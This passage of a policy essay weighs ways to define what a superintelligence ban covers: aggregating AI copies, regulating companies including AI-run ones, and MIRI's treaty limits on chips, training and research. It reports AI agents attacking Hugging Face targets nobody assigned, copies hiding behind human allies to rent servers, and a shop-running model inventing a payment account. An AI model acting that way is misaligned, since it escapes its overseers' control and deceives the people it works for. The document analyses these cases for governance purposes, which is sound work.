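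But a company can run more copies than the hardware for a single training run could support, because large AI companies keep adding hardware. The research group Epoch AI measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", after an Nvidia chip. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* puts the chip's peak speed at about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. A million of these chips could in theory run 20 million copies at Karnofsky's estimate of the computing power each copy needs, or 2 million at the higher estimate. The actual numbers would be lower, because chips fall well short of their peak speed in practice.

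The closest published estimate is Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Anson Ho and Jaime Sevilla. They concluded that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on the narrow set of tasks that AI could already do. They called the calculation speculative. A personal blog post, 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), estimates only 6.8 million for the whole world. It assumes a 40-hour week for each digital employee, and one of its methods starts from what customers pay for AI rather than from what the chips could do. Estimates that differ this much are too rough to write into a statute.

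According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Two more years at that rate would raise the number of AI workers from tens of millions to hundreds of millions. In October 2026 Epoch AI wrote that current data-centre construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. The hardware for a population as large as Karnofsky described may therefore exist within a few years. It is much less certain that a model able to do nearly all remote work will exist by then.

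### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of copies of one AI model. He repeated the description in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could use a computer as a remote worker does, and could work alone for days or weeks. The computers that trained the model could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies could work separately or together, perhaps with groups fine-tuned for particular jobs.

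A million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine 50 million geniuses appearing in about 2027 and taking ten mental actions for every one that other countries take. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* similarly predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed, on only 6% of its computing power.

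Amodei's country of geniuses is a weaker argument for counting copies than Karnofsky's population, because a test for superhuman ability would probably flag a single genius. A ban on the model would then be enough. The same test would not flag any one of Karnofsky's copies, so a ban would cover them only if it counted them together.

Amodei's own proposals also focus on models. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he wrote that the country of geniuses could arrive if current trends lasted another year or two, and he proposed mandatory testing of models above a threshold of training compute. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he described the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet,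 a network of hijacked computers. The incident is evidence that copies can cooperate on a goal nobody gave them, but it involved about a thousand agents and is weak evidence of what millions would do.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposes principles for a law instead. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers blocking models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety to capping computing power. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors, except for safety work. That would limit what the copies do, but the company could still run any number of them on other projects. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control", as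 Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

### A draft clause

An aggregation clause has to settle which copies count, over what period and under whose control. It could read as follows, with invented numbers:

> The regulator shall test as one system all the copies that a person directs and that work together. Copies work together if each contributes to a common result. They need not have the same weights or exchange messages, and the person need not have intended them to cooperate. A person directs a copy by setting its tasks, whoever owns the computer. Companies under common control are one person. A person must notify the regulator before using more than 10,000 H100-equivalents for such copies, averaged over any 30 days, or more than 100,000 on any one day. This notice requirement applies only to models that can do at least half of the tasks in the regulator's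 test of remote office work.

The clause applies whether or not the weights match, because an operator could otherwise fine-tune each copy slightly and claim to be running ten thousand different models. It also applies whether or not the copies exchange messages, because they can divide up a job without communicating. If ten thousand agents each try a different way into a bank's network, and the operator collects the results, they have made one attack. Paragraph 2 leaves out intent because the agents in the Hugging Face attack went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. A prosecutor would still have to prove recklessness to send anyone to prison.

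Counting computing power takes into account how fast the copies run, which a simple count of copies would miss. Ten thousand H100-equivalents could run at most about 20,000 copies at 10^15 operations per second each. Over 30 days they would do up to 5 × 10^25 operations, which is more than the EU's threshold for a systemic-risk model. Measuring in H100-equivalents also lets an inspector add up different chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* rates a Google TPUv7 chip at about 2.3 times an H100, so 5,000 of them would exceed a limit of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

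Without the one-day limit, an operator could use 300,000 chips for a single day, leave them idle for the other 29, and still average 10,000. A cyberattack may need only a day. Both limits would have to fall over time. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI falls 13-fold a year, and to the extent that this is because models need less computing power, the same chips can run more copies each year.

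Owning the computers would be a poor test of control. Cloud companies own nearly all the computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's documentation. Under an ownership rule, Microsoft and Oracle would be responsible for some of OpenAI's agents without knowing what those agents were doing.

### A cloud provider with millions of users

Suppose a provider runs five million copies at once for three million customers, who are writing emails, fixing code and planning holidays. A rule that counted every copy an operator runs would always put the provider over the limit, so it would have to shut down or get an exemption, even though its customers' copies have nothing to do with each other.

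Under the draft, the regulator would count copies by customer, and nearly all customers would be far below the limit. A drug company that runs 30,000 copies on one research project might exceed it, and would then have to notify the regulator itself. If the provider used 400,000 copies for its own research at night, those would count as the provider's. The provider would therefore need records of who set each copy's tasks, because its own project could otherwise go unnoticed among its customers' traffic.

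The records would also have to identify the real customer. In Karnofsky's scenario, the copies rent servers through human allies, and to a provider they might look like a small investment firm that has started to buy a lot of computing power. A provider that checked only names and credit cards would miss them.

The provider's position would be less clear if all the copies shared a memory and used it to give better answers. A prosecutor could argue that five million copies were contributing to a common result, a better product, while the defence would argue that each customer got a separate result. The defence's reading seems right, but the clause should include it explicitly, since the provider's whole business would depend on it.

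A stricter rule would count every copy that the provider *could* direct. The provider might be able to change the instructions of all five million copies with one update. But this rule would cover every large AI service, including the harmless ones. Requiring several people to approve any such update would reduce the risk and be much less burdensome.

### Objections

The most common worry is that a quantity rule would cover ordinary software. Hundreds of millions of phones run copies of the same spam filter, and a bank might use 20,000 agents to read invoices. Paragraph 5 excludes the spam filter because it can do only one thing. The bank might have to notify the regulator, but notification isn't a violation. The ban would apply only if the copies together exceeded the ban's capability threshold, and an inspector could probably rule that out from the bank's logs. A full test would be expensive,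 since running 10,000 chips for a day at $2 an hour per chip costs $480,000.

Critics can also appeal to Bostrom, who separates the quality of minds from their number, and argue that a crowd of ordinary minds isn't superintelligent in the sense that matters. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, similarly separates the number of digital workers from the share of tasks they can do, and adding workers doesn't by itself raise that share. Ten million copies that can't design an enzyme may still fail to design one together, and Epoch AI's tens of millions of workers have this limitation. But Bostrom also counts a sufficiently capable collective as a superintelligence, and Karnofsky's copies can already do everything a remote worker does. The objection is a good reason to set a minimum level of ability, like the one in paragraph 5, but a weaker reason to ignore the number of copies above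 that level.

The number of copies may also matter less than Karnofsky's sum suggests. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* points out that AIs doing research need chips for experiments as well as for thinking. If the copies' ideas are no better than those of the best human researchers, it may make sense to run no copies and use every chip for experiments. In a footnote to his 2024 essay, quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei also predicts that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what smarter AI can achieve. These limits apply most clearly to laboratory science and AI research. Fraud, hacking and persuasion need far fewer experiments, and they are closer to what Karnofsky fears.

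*Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a response to Karnofsky on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that people could manage hundreds of millions of new workers arriving within about a year, or would find uses for them outside certain sectors. Its author, who writes as a non-specialist, still finds an AI takeover plausible and doesn't think it requires such large numbers. If a few hundred thousand copies could be enough, a legal limit based on Karnofsky's 300 million would be far too high, and nobody has a tested method for finding the right one. Legislators can set the notification limit low because an unnecessary notification does little harm. The capability threshold that makes a fleet illegal is harder to set, because inspectors would have to know how much ability each additional copy adds.

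## The case for the company, including a company run by AI

A regulator who can't tell how much ability each extra copy of a model adds could monitor the organisation that pays for all the copies. Under entity-based regulation, a company takes on legal duties because of a characteristic such as a very large research budget, regardless of what its individual models can do. American banks and insurers already work under rules of this kind. A more radical argument is that a company could itself be the superintelligence if AI did its research, management and daily work.

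### Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, made the fullest case for applying this approach to AI. Their proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only research on models meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person counts. They offer the $1 billion figure as an illustration, and a legislature could choose another sum or count only computing costs.

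Much of the case for regulating companies rests on a model called o1. OpenAI released it in September 2024, the same month that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill to regulate models trained with more than 10^26 operations. o1 works through a problem before answering and usually does better with more time. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly used too little computing power for the bill to cover it. A rule that applied to companies above a certain level of research spending would have covered OpenAI however small the model was.

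A spending rule also avoids some awkward questions about what to count. If a training run crashes and restarts from a saved checkpoint, the developer has to decide whether to count the repeated work. A harder case arises when a model above the threshold discovers a more efficient design, and the developer uses it to train a successor below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the successor should be covered because a covered model helped invent it. This question doesn't arise under a spending rule, but the rule creates accounting disputes of its own. For example, a developer that uses the same chips to serve customers during the day and run experiments at night would have to divide the bill between them.

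A trigger based on a dangerous ability has a different fault, because a developer could avoid regulation by not looking for that ability. A spending trigger applies whether or not the company knows what its models can do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also describe dangers that no test of a single model would find. A spy could steal a training method and use it to build a powerful model elsewhere. An employee could sabotage the company's safety systems. Or a developer might own a capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a much weaker model that knows about them, and the two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. They therefore compare AI developers with banks. A drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product dangerous overnight.

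Regulating the company avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. A covered company could report at regular intervals on any major new ability or dangerous tendency it had found in anything it was training, storing or running. The next report would cover a merged or distilled model like any other. The company would also report any major decision it made between reports, such as connecting a model to a much more powerful system.

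### Evasion, cheap rivals and weak duties

The obvious way to evade a spending trigger is to split the research among several companies. Courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Under labour law they can treat closely linked businesses as one employer, and under banking law they look for common control. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten frontier companies in the United States, so they expect an artificial split to be easy to spot.

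They are less confident about small companies that catch up. If dangerous abilities become cheap, a developer far below $1 billion could have them, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. They still think the leading companies would need rules of their own. Covering only those companies may be enough for a law meant mainly to gather information, because missing one small developer leaves a gap in the government's knowledge. But a ban fails if it misses the one company building a superintelligence.

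The trigger is also based on research spending, so it misses heavy users. A bank that rents a model and runs a million copies spends nothing on developing it. Legislators could also count spending on running AI, but the law would then cover many large businesses that use it for routine office work.

Others would keep the model as the trigger for regulation. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, wants Congress to have a federal standards centre define frontier models by the abilities that create the risk, and update the definition over time. This would suit a ban better in one respect, because it concerns what the AI can do, but it would also bring back the incentive not to look for those abilities.

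According to the advocacy group ARI, each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and no external standard stopped them. A proposal described by Lawfare would create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body whose rules would legally bind every frontier developer. A government agency would supervise it, and companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Critics fear that the industry would come to control such a body, or that the body would overregulate companies.

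Ball and Ramakrishnan don't propose a ban or take a position on how strict the duties should be. They mention a range from public disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear power plants face. A ban could use their trigger to decide which companies to inspect, but it would still have to define what inspectors should look for.

### Patel's fully automated firm

In *What will automated firms look like?* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines a company whose workers and managers are all AIs. He thinks most people picture advanced AI as a clever assistant and overlook what happens when a whole company consists of software. He writes that the collective advantages of AIs "have nothing to do with raw IQ" (quoted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution in *The wisdom of Dwarkesh*, 2025).

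Patel's firm could copy a brilliant engineer thousands of times, including the engineer's judgement and unwritten knowledge of how the company works. Its chief executive could also run thousands of copies of itself to read every report and sit in on every project, whereas a human executive sees only what several layers of managers pass upward.

Patel also argues that successful human companies struggle to reproduce themselves because a new office doesn't automatically acquire the habits that made the old one good. An automated firm could duplicate its entire staff and their working relationships. Competition would then select among companies much as natural selection works on genes, with the best ones spreading in nearly exact copies.

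Whether such a company would be a superintelligence depends on how much organisation can add to workers who are individually no better than people. But even if a law already counts copies together, naming the company would still be useful, because an order against the company would prevent it from recovering by switching models. Suppose a firm runs on one supplier's model, a regulator orders it to stop using that model, and it switches to a competitor's lawful model the next day. The firm still has its records, customers, money and procedures, so it may recover most of its ability within weeks.

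### Companies without human members

A law that targets companies usually assumes there are people inside them to obey it. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law may allow a company with no people in it. His method uses a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, can write most of its rules. The founder sets up an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a particular piece of software decides, and then withdraws. This leaves the software in control of a legal person that can own property and make contracts.

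Under a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC normally dissolves after 90 days without members. Bayern argues that the operating agreement can override this default. The lawyer Matthew Scherer has disputed Bayern's reading of the statutes, and a court might well refuse to recognise a company without members. An ordinary Delaware corporation would be less suitable for an AI to run, because state law requires every director to be a human being. But that rule alone wouldn't stop a human director from approving whatever the AI recommends.

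Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took up the idea in a 2018 article, *Algorithmic Entities*. He expected companies without human controllers to do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to arrest is an advantage. He also doubted that governments could prevent such companies, because states and countries compete for registrations, a company can move its registration quickly, and officials often can't tell who controls one. In March 2025 the US Treasury made control harder to trace by exempting domestic companies from a duty to report their real owners.

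A superintelligence ban would have the same difficulty with punishment. A court can dissolve a company that has no members and seize its assets, but it can't send anyone to prison unless it finds the founder. The simplest remedy is to require every company that runs AI above a certain scale to name a person who has the power to stop it and is liable for failing to. LoPucki's objection that a company can move abroad would still apply, although its chips and bank accounts would have to be in some country, where the government could seize them.

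### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

AI companies are the best place to look for early signs of an automated firm, since they have the newest models and strong reasons to use them. In September 2026 Anthropic published a prototype R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic went through internal records, including Slack messages, and placed the work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

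Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. About 30,000 agents were working at any moment on the company's most-used internal platform.

The index is weak evidence for how close Anthropic is to running without people. Anthropic's own models did the rating, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. A share of work also doesn't show who made the important choices, since one person can decide in an afternoon what thousands of agents will do for the next month.

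As an outside check, staff at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures AI abilities, spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed around 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or three times would not have surprised them. AI probably caused most of the speed-up. Employees said AI's contribution came mainly from helping people, and less from working alone.

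Most readers can't check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the deleted material could help other developers go faster. The staff's estimates are also hard to reconcile with the overall figure. According to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. They may have been too optimistic. If they were right, something other than their work must be limiting progress, such as the computing power available for experiments.

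The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers from a simple extrapolation that AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year. METR's researchers are more careful. They saw no significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but their view changed several times as they learned more.

Another of METR's findings matters more for a law that relies on company reports. METR judged that the public risk report Anthropic issued in August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, similarly warns that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to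 its employees', Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A statute could require every large developer to do the same.

### OpenAI's research intern and Anthropic's shop

On 6 September 2026, in a post called *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. OpenAI made the measurements itself. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher, a much more independent system, by March 2028.

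Research is only part of running a company. In spring 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices, dealt with suppliers and answered customers, and people restocked the shelves when it asked. It lost money, partly because customers talked it into discounts and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. It also made up a payment account. In a second phase later that year, newer models and better tools mostly ended the weekly losses.

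The trial gives some reason to doubt that skill at research automatically brings skill at business, though the shop was tiny and the models of 2025 are much weaker than today's. The model could write good software, but a customer could get a discount from it by telling a sad story.

### Human corporations as a precedent

Critics of the idea that a company could be a superintelligence point out that large companies already do things no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner, as Airbus does. In a 2017 talk, the novelist Charles Stross described corporations as a very old and very slow kind of AI. If outperforming every individual were enough to make an organisation superintelligent, a ban on superintelligent organisations would cover many existing companies.

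This objection works only against a badly written threshold. Bostrom avoids the problem by defining a collective superintelligence in comparison with existing organisations, and a law about companies could do the same. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that corporations are superhuman only at work that divides well among many people. On a problem that one mind has to solve, a company can do little better than its best employee.

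Governments also sometimes act against powerful companies. By the early nineteenth century the East India Company had an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's, and in 1858 the British government took over its rule in India. Competition authorities break up companies on much milder grounds. These precedents support regulating an automated company but offer little guidance on whether to forbid one in advance.

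The strongest reply to the objection is that a human company needs its employees' consent. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract expire. Managers who want to break the law must find people willing to do the work and keep quiet about it. If copies of one model did all the jobs, a manager would need to persuade only the model. The copies might refuse a criminal order, and a well-designed model should, but they would probably all refuse or all obey, because they would share the same flaws.

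Speed also makes outside control harder. Copies that think ten times as fast as people and never stop do 42 ordinary weeks' work in one calendar week. If a regulator took six months to investigate a decision, the company would have done about 21 years' work since making it. Factories, customers and courts would still move at their usual pace and slow the company's actions, but its planning would be far ahead of anyone trying to restrain it.

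Copying also weakens a limit on growth. Companies usually expand no faster than they can hire and train people, which gives competitors and governments time to respond. An automated company could expand as quickly as it could rent computers. It would not necessarily gain from doing so, since a badly run company may lose money faster with ten times the staff.

### Markers of an AI-run company

A statute would need markers that an auditor can check. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a research paper, proposes several measures that could be adapted, including how much research spending goes to capital (such as computers) and how researchers divide their time. The table applies four possible markers to Anthropic in August 2026, the office shop, and two invented companies. The invented companies are a trading fund with ten employees, where software places every order, and the software company from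 the first section, where six people supervise several thousand copies.

| Marker | Anthropic | Office shop | Trading fund | Six-person software company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running AI costs more than wages | Not public | Probably | Possibly | Yes |
| AI leads more than half of the work | No, 26% of AI research | Yes | Yes, for trades | Yes |
| People fail to stop bad decisions | Not known | Sometimes | Depends on the staff | Quite likely |
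| Could run for 30 days without staff | No | No, people restocked it | Possibly | Probably |

Auditors could read the cost of AI from the accounts, but the figure is misleading when prices fall. Suppose a company spends $13 million on AI and $5 million on wages, and the price of AI then falls to a thirteenth. The company now pays $1 million for the same AI work, which is less than its wages, so it no longer meets the marker even though no human has replaced any of the AI. Working hours can also mislead. At Anthropic, agents' working hours overtook people's in March 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, but agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input.

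The share of work that AI leads is a more relevant measure, but a company could lower the reported share without changing how much of the thinking AI does. It could split each task into pieces and have an employee approve each one, which would move the work from AL4 to AL3.

Running without staff for 30 days would be good evidence that AI runs a company, but the obvious way to test this is to send everyone home and leave the AI in charge. An auditor could instead switch the AI off for two days. If the company collapsed, its managers could hardly threaten to stop the AI. However, dependence on software doesn't prove that the software is in charge, since an airline would also collapse without its booking system.

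Checking whether people can stop bad decisions seems the most promising of the four, because it tests the safeguard that human companies have. People could not approve every action. Anthropic's monitoring system examined more than a billion agent decisions in August, and spending ten seconds on each would take about 17,000 full-time employees. Automated monitors now do most of this work. One flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 reach a human.

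A law could list the decisions that a person must approve, such as large payments, new contracts, access to outside networks and the training of a successor model. Auditors could secretly add harmful requests to the approval queue and record how many the staff reject. The US government tests airport security this way. In 2015 its undercover teams got banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts, so requiring human review doesn't guarantee that harmful requests will be caught.

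None of these markers measures capability. The office shop probably meets three of them, at least partly, yet it couldn't run a profitable snack business. A law would have to add a size test, perhaps by adapting Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion threshold to include the cost of running AI. It could bar companies above that size from operating if their staff repeatedly failed the approval test. The six-person software company could comply by hiring more reviewers. That would preserve human control over the company, but it would not stop a well-staffed company from building a superintelligent model, so a ban would still need a separate limit on what the AI can do.

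Auditors would also have to inspect companies often. Auditors visiting Anthropic in February 2026 would have found Claude leading almost none of its research, and that finding would have been out of date for months by the next annual audit.

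## The case for limiting chips, training runs and research instead

An audit, like a test, can only find an ability that already exists. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks waiting until then is too late for superintelligence, so it wants governments to limit the chips, training runs and research that could produce one. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries, and a technical body would coordinate inspections. The paper's 2026 conference version presents the treaty as one way to carry out the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute's statement calls for.

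### Why the limits come before any test

The drafters would prefer to limit AI by what it can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it, so they limit computing power instead. Scher (2025), in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, compares AI development to driving towards a cliff edge in fog. The driver knows the edge is getting closer but not where it is, so the safest choice is to brake early.

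Their other reason is that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Inspectors then have to check how everyone uses AI day to day, as well as whether anyone is training a dangerous model.

The strength of this case depends on how large the risk is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify stopping. Someone who thinks the chance is far lower, or who expects plenty of warning before AI becomes dangerous, could reasonably prefer to keep testing and stop later.

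### The definition and the presumption

The draft defines superintelligence as any AI with such superhuman cognitive performance that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It defines AI as a "computational system" that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning or action. The definition of superintelligence is as ambiguous as those in the American and British bills about whether cooperating copies count together. It also cannot be tested directly.

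In practice very little depends on the definition, because MIRI's draft says that any AI development that breaks the treaty's training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An inspector therefore has to prove only that a training run was too large. Developers can contest the EU's presumption about models above 10^25 operations, but they can't contest this one, so a developer with a harmless purpose has to get permission before exceeding the limits.

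The draft also lets other countries act against anyone whose activities aim at superintelligence, first through measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, by sabotaging or bombing data centres. Under the presumption, an oversized training run would count as such an activity, even if the model turned out to be mediocre.

### Limits on training

The limits differ for training a new model and for post-training, the draft's term for further training of a finished model. Any further training of a model from before the treaty also counts as post-training.

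| Activity | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any training | Up to 10^22 | No report or approval |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 | Report and approval |
| Training a new model | More than 10^24 | Forbidden |
| Post-training | 10^22 to 10^23 | Report and approval |
| Post-training | More than 10^23 | Forbidden |

A developer who needs approval must hand over its training code, give the technical body supervised access to the data and estimate the total number of operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both agree in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body can ask for saved versions of the model during training and pause the run if they look worrying. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It,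 Everyone Dies*, was looser. It would have counted 30 days of silence from the international agency as approval, unless the agency asked for more time.

The upper limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the leading edge in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times what the treaty would allow. Scher and colleagues chose the limit partly to leave room for better training methods. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set limits so low that the naval powers had to scrap dozens of large warships.

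The MIRI draft's post-training limit is even stricter. The hospital group in the earlier example, which fine-tunes a large model on medical records with 2 × 10^23 operations, would break it unless the technical body granted an exception for medical technology. The European Commission's guidelines treat the same group as an ordinary user.

### Limits on chips

A limit on operations is hard to enforce if nobody knows who has the chips to perform them. The draft therefore gives countries 120 days to put every "covered chip cluster" in a facility that inspectors can monitor. A cluster is covered if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

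A small unmonitored cluster of sixteen H100s, running at realistic efficiency, would take about a week to reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the prohibition threshold of 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach the prohibition threshold in under three hours.

The 16-chip limit is a compromise between safety and what inspectors can find. *Article II* from If Anyone Builds It notes that 16 is twice the number the book called clearly safe, and Scher's talk used eight. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could locate clusters of 10,000 chips or more, because each H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be very hard to find.

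A developer might try to get around the rule by linking many small clusters over the internet. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections between them, or work together on the same job over a network. This is like the aggregation clause discussed earlier, but it adds up chips instead of copies of an AI.

Inspectors would also have to tell permitted work from forbidden work inside the monitored facilities. Training with current methods requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does, so connecting groups of chips with slow cables could prevent training while still letting the chips run finished models. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work and check whether the results match. If these methods failed, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

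### Limits on research

The draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It also restricts work on training across scattered computers, more efficient AI chips and better ways to manufacture them. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it didn't advance general abilities.

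The reason for limiting research is that computing power and better methods both improve AI, so progress could continue if a treaty limited only one of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous AI, and governments would have to monitor them too.

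The research ban is the hardest part to enforce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for inspectors to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. Their plan would also include protections for whistleblowers and auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher still calls verifying the ban one of the plan's weak points, because a small secret team would be hard to detect. Tracking people would also achieve less if AI were doing most of the research.

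### Why the unit stops mattering

Limits on chips, training runs and research apply before there is a model, system or collective to examine. The fleet of ten thousand copies that the American bills could miss ran on a model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The company couldn't have trained that model under the MIRI treaty, so no court would have to decide whether its copies formed one system. It also wouldn't matter whether the model became dangerous only with a better scaffold or only in large numbers.

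Limiting chips, training runs and research avoids the question of what a superintelligence is by stopping everything that depends on a larger model, including products that nobody would call superintelligent.

### Where the choice returns

The treaty would let people go on using existing models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 operations in mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. The draft also sets no limit on the number of copies. The Executive Council, which at first would consist of the United States and China, could indirectly limit how many copies the world could run by capping the number of new chips made each year. But one operator could still use a whole monitored data centre to run copies that work on a single project.

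It is also unclear how the draft treaty would treat a better scaffold for an old model. The commentary on the draft would restrict advances in how people run AI, but the treaty's own list of restricted research refers to training methods. The commentary adds that the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old AI much better at some task, but the article on testing covers only models that developers train or retrain under the treaty. An old model with new software could therefore escape testing, even though it is the clearest case for regulating systems.

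The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, including large searches for the best training settings if they update those parameters. It has no explicit rule for adding up separate runs, so a developer could post-train an old model a hundred times, using 9 × 10^21 operations each time, and reach 9 × 10^23 in total without any run crossing the reporting threshold. On 16 unmonitored H100s this would take about 22 months, so the chip rule limits this workaround. In a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s it would take about two and a half hours, and the inspectors would need authority to treat the hundred runs as one.

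Merging models is another gap, because averaging the weights of two models involves no learning or search and so might not count as training.

### The 2023 compute cap

An earlier proposal was stricter about existing models. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, also set the upper limit at 10^24 operations, but proposed banning the development, deployment, transfer, possession and use of any AI system above it. By 2023 OpenAI was already selling GPT-4, which took more than 10^25 operations to train, according to estimates cited in MIRI's *Summary*. Read literally, Miotti's treaty would have outlawed GPT-4.

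| | Miotti's treaty (2023) | MIRI's agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Exceeds human-level performance in most or all domains | Could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity |
| Upper limit | 10^24 operations | 10^24 for new models, 10^23 for post-training |
| Lower limit | 10^21, with safety regulation above it | 10^22, with approval and monitoring above it |
| Existing models above the limit | Nobody may possess or use them | People may keep using them |
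| Chips | States report large concentrations | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents go into monitored facilities |
| Research | No general limit | Some banned, some monitored |

Miotti also expected better algorithms and new prompting techniques to reduce the computing power that dangerous AI needs, so he proposed reviewing the limits at least once a year. Under MIRI's proposal, a technical body could change the limits at any time. Its director could make an urgent change at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

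Miotti's treaty separately bans developing or using human-level AI and superintelligence, however much computing power they took to build. The ban could therefore cover a superintelligence built with very little computing power, which MIRI's training limits would not catch. But somebody would have to recognise such a system, so the problem of identification comes back.

### Harmless work

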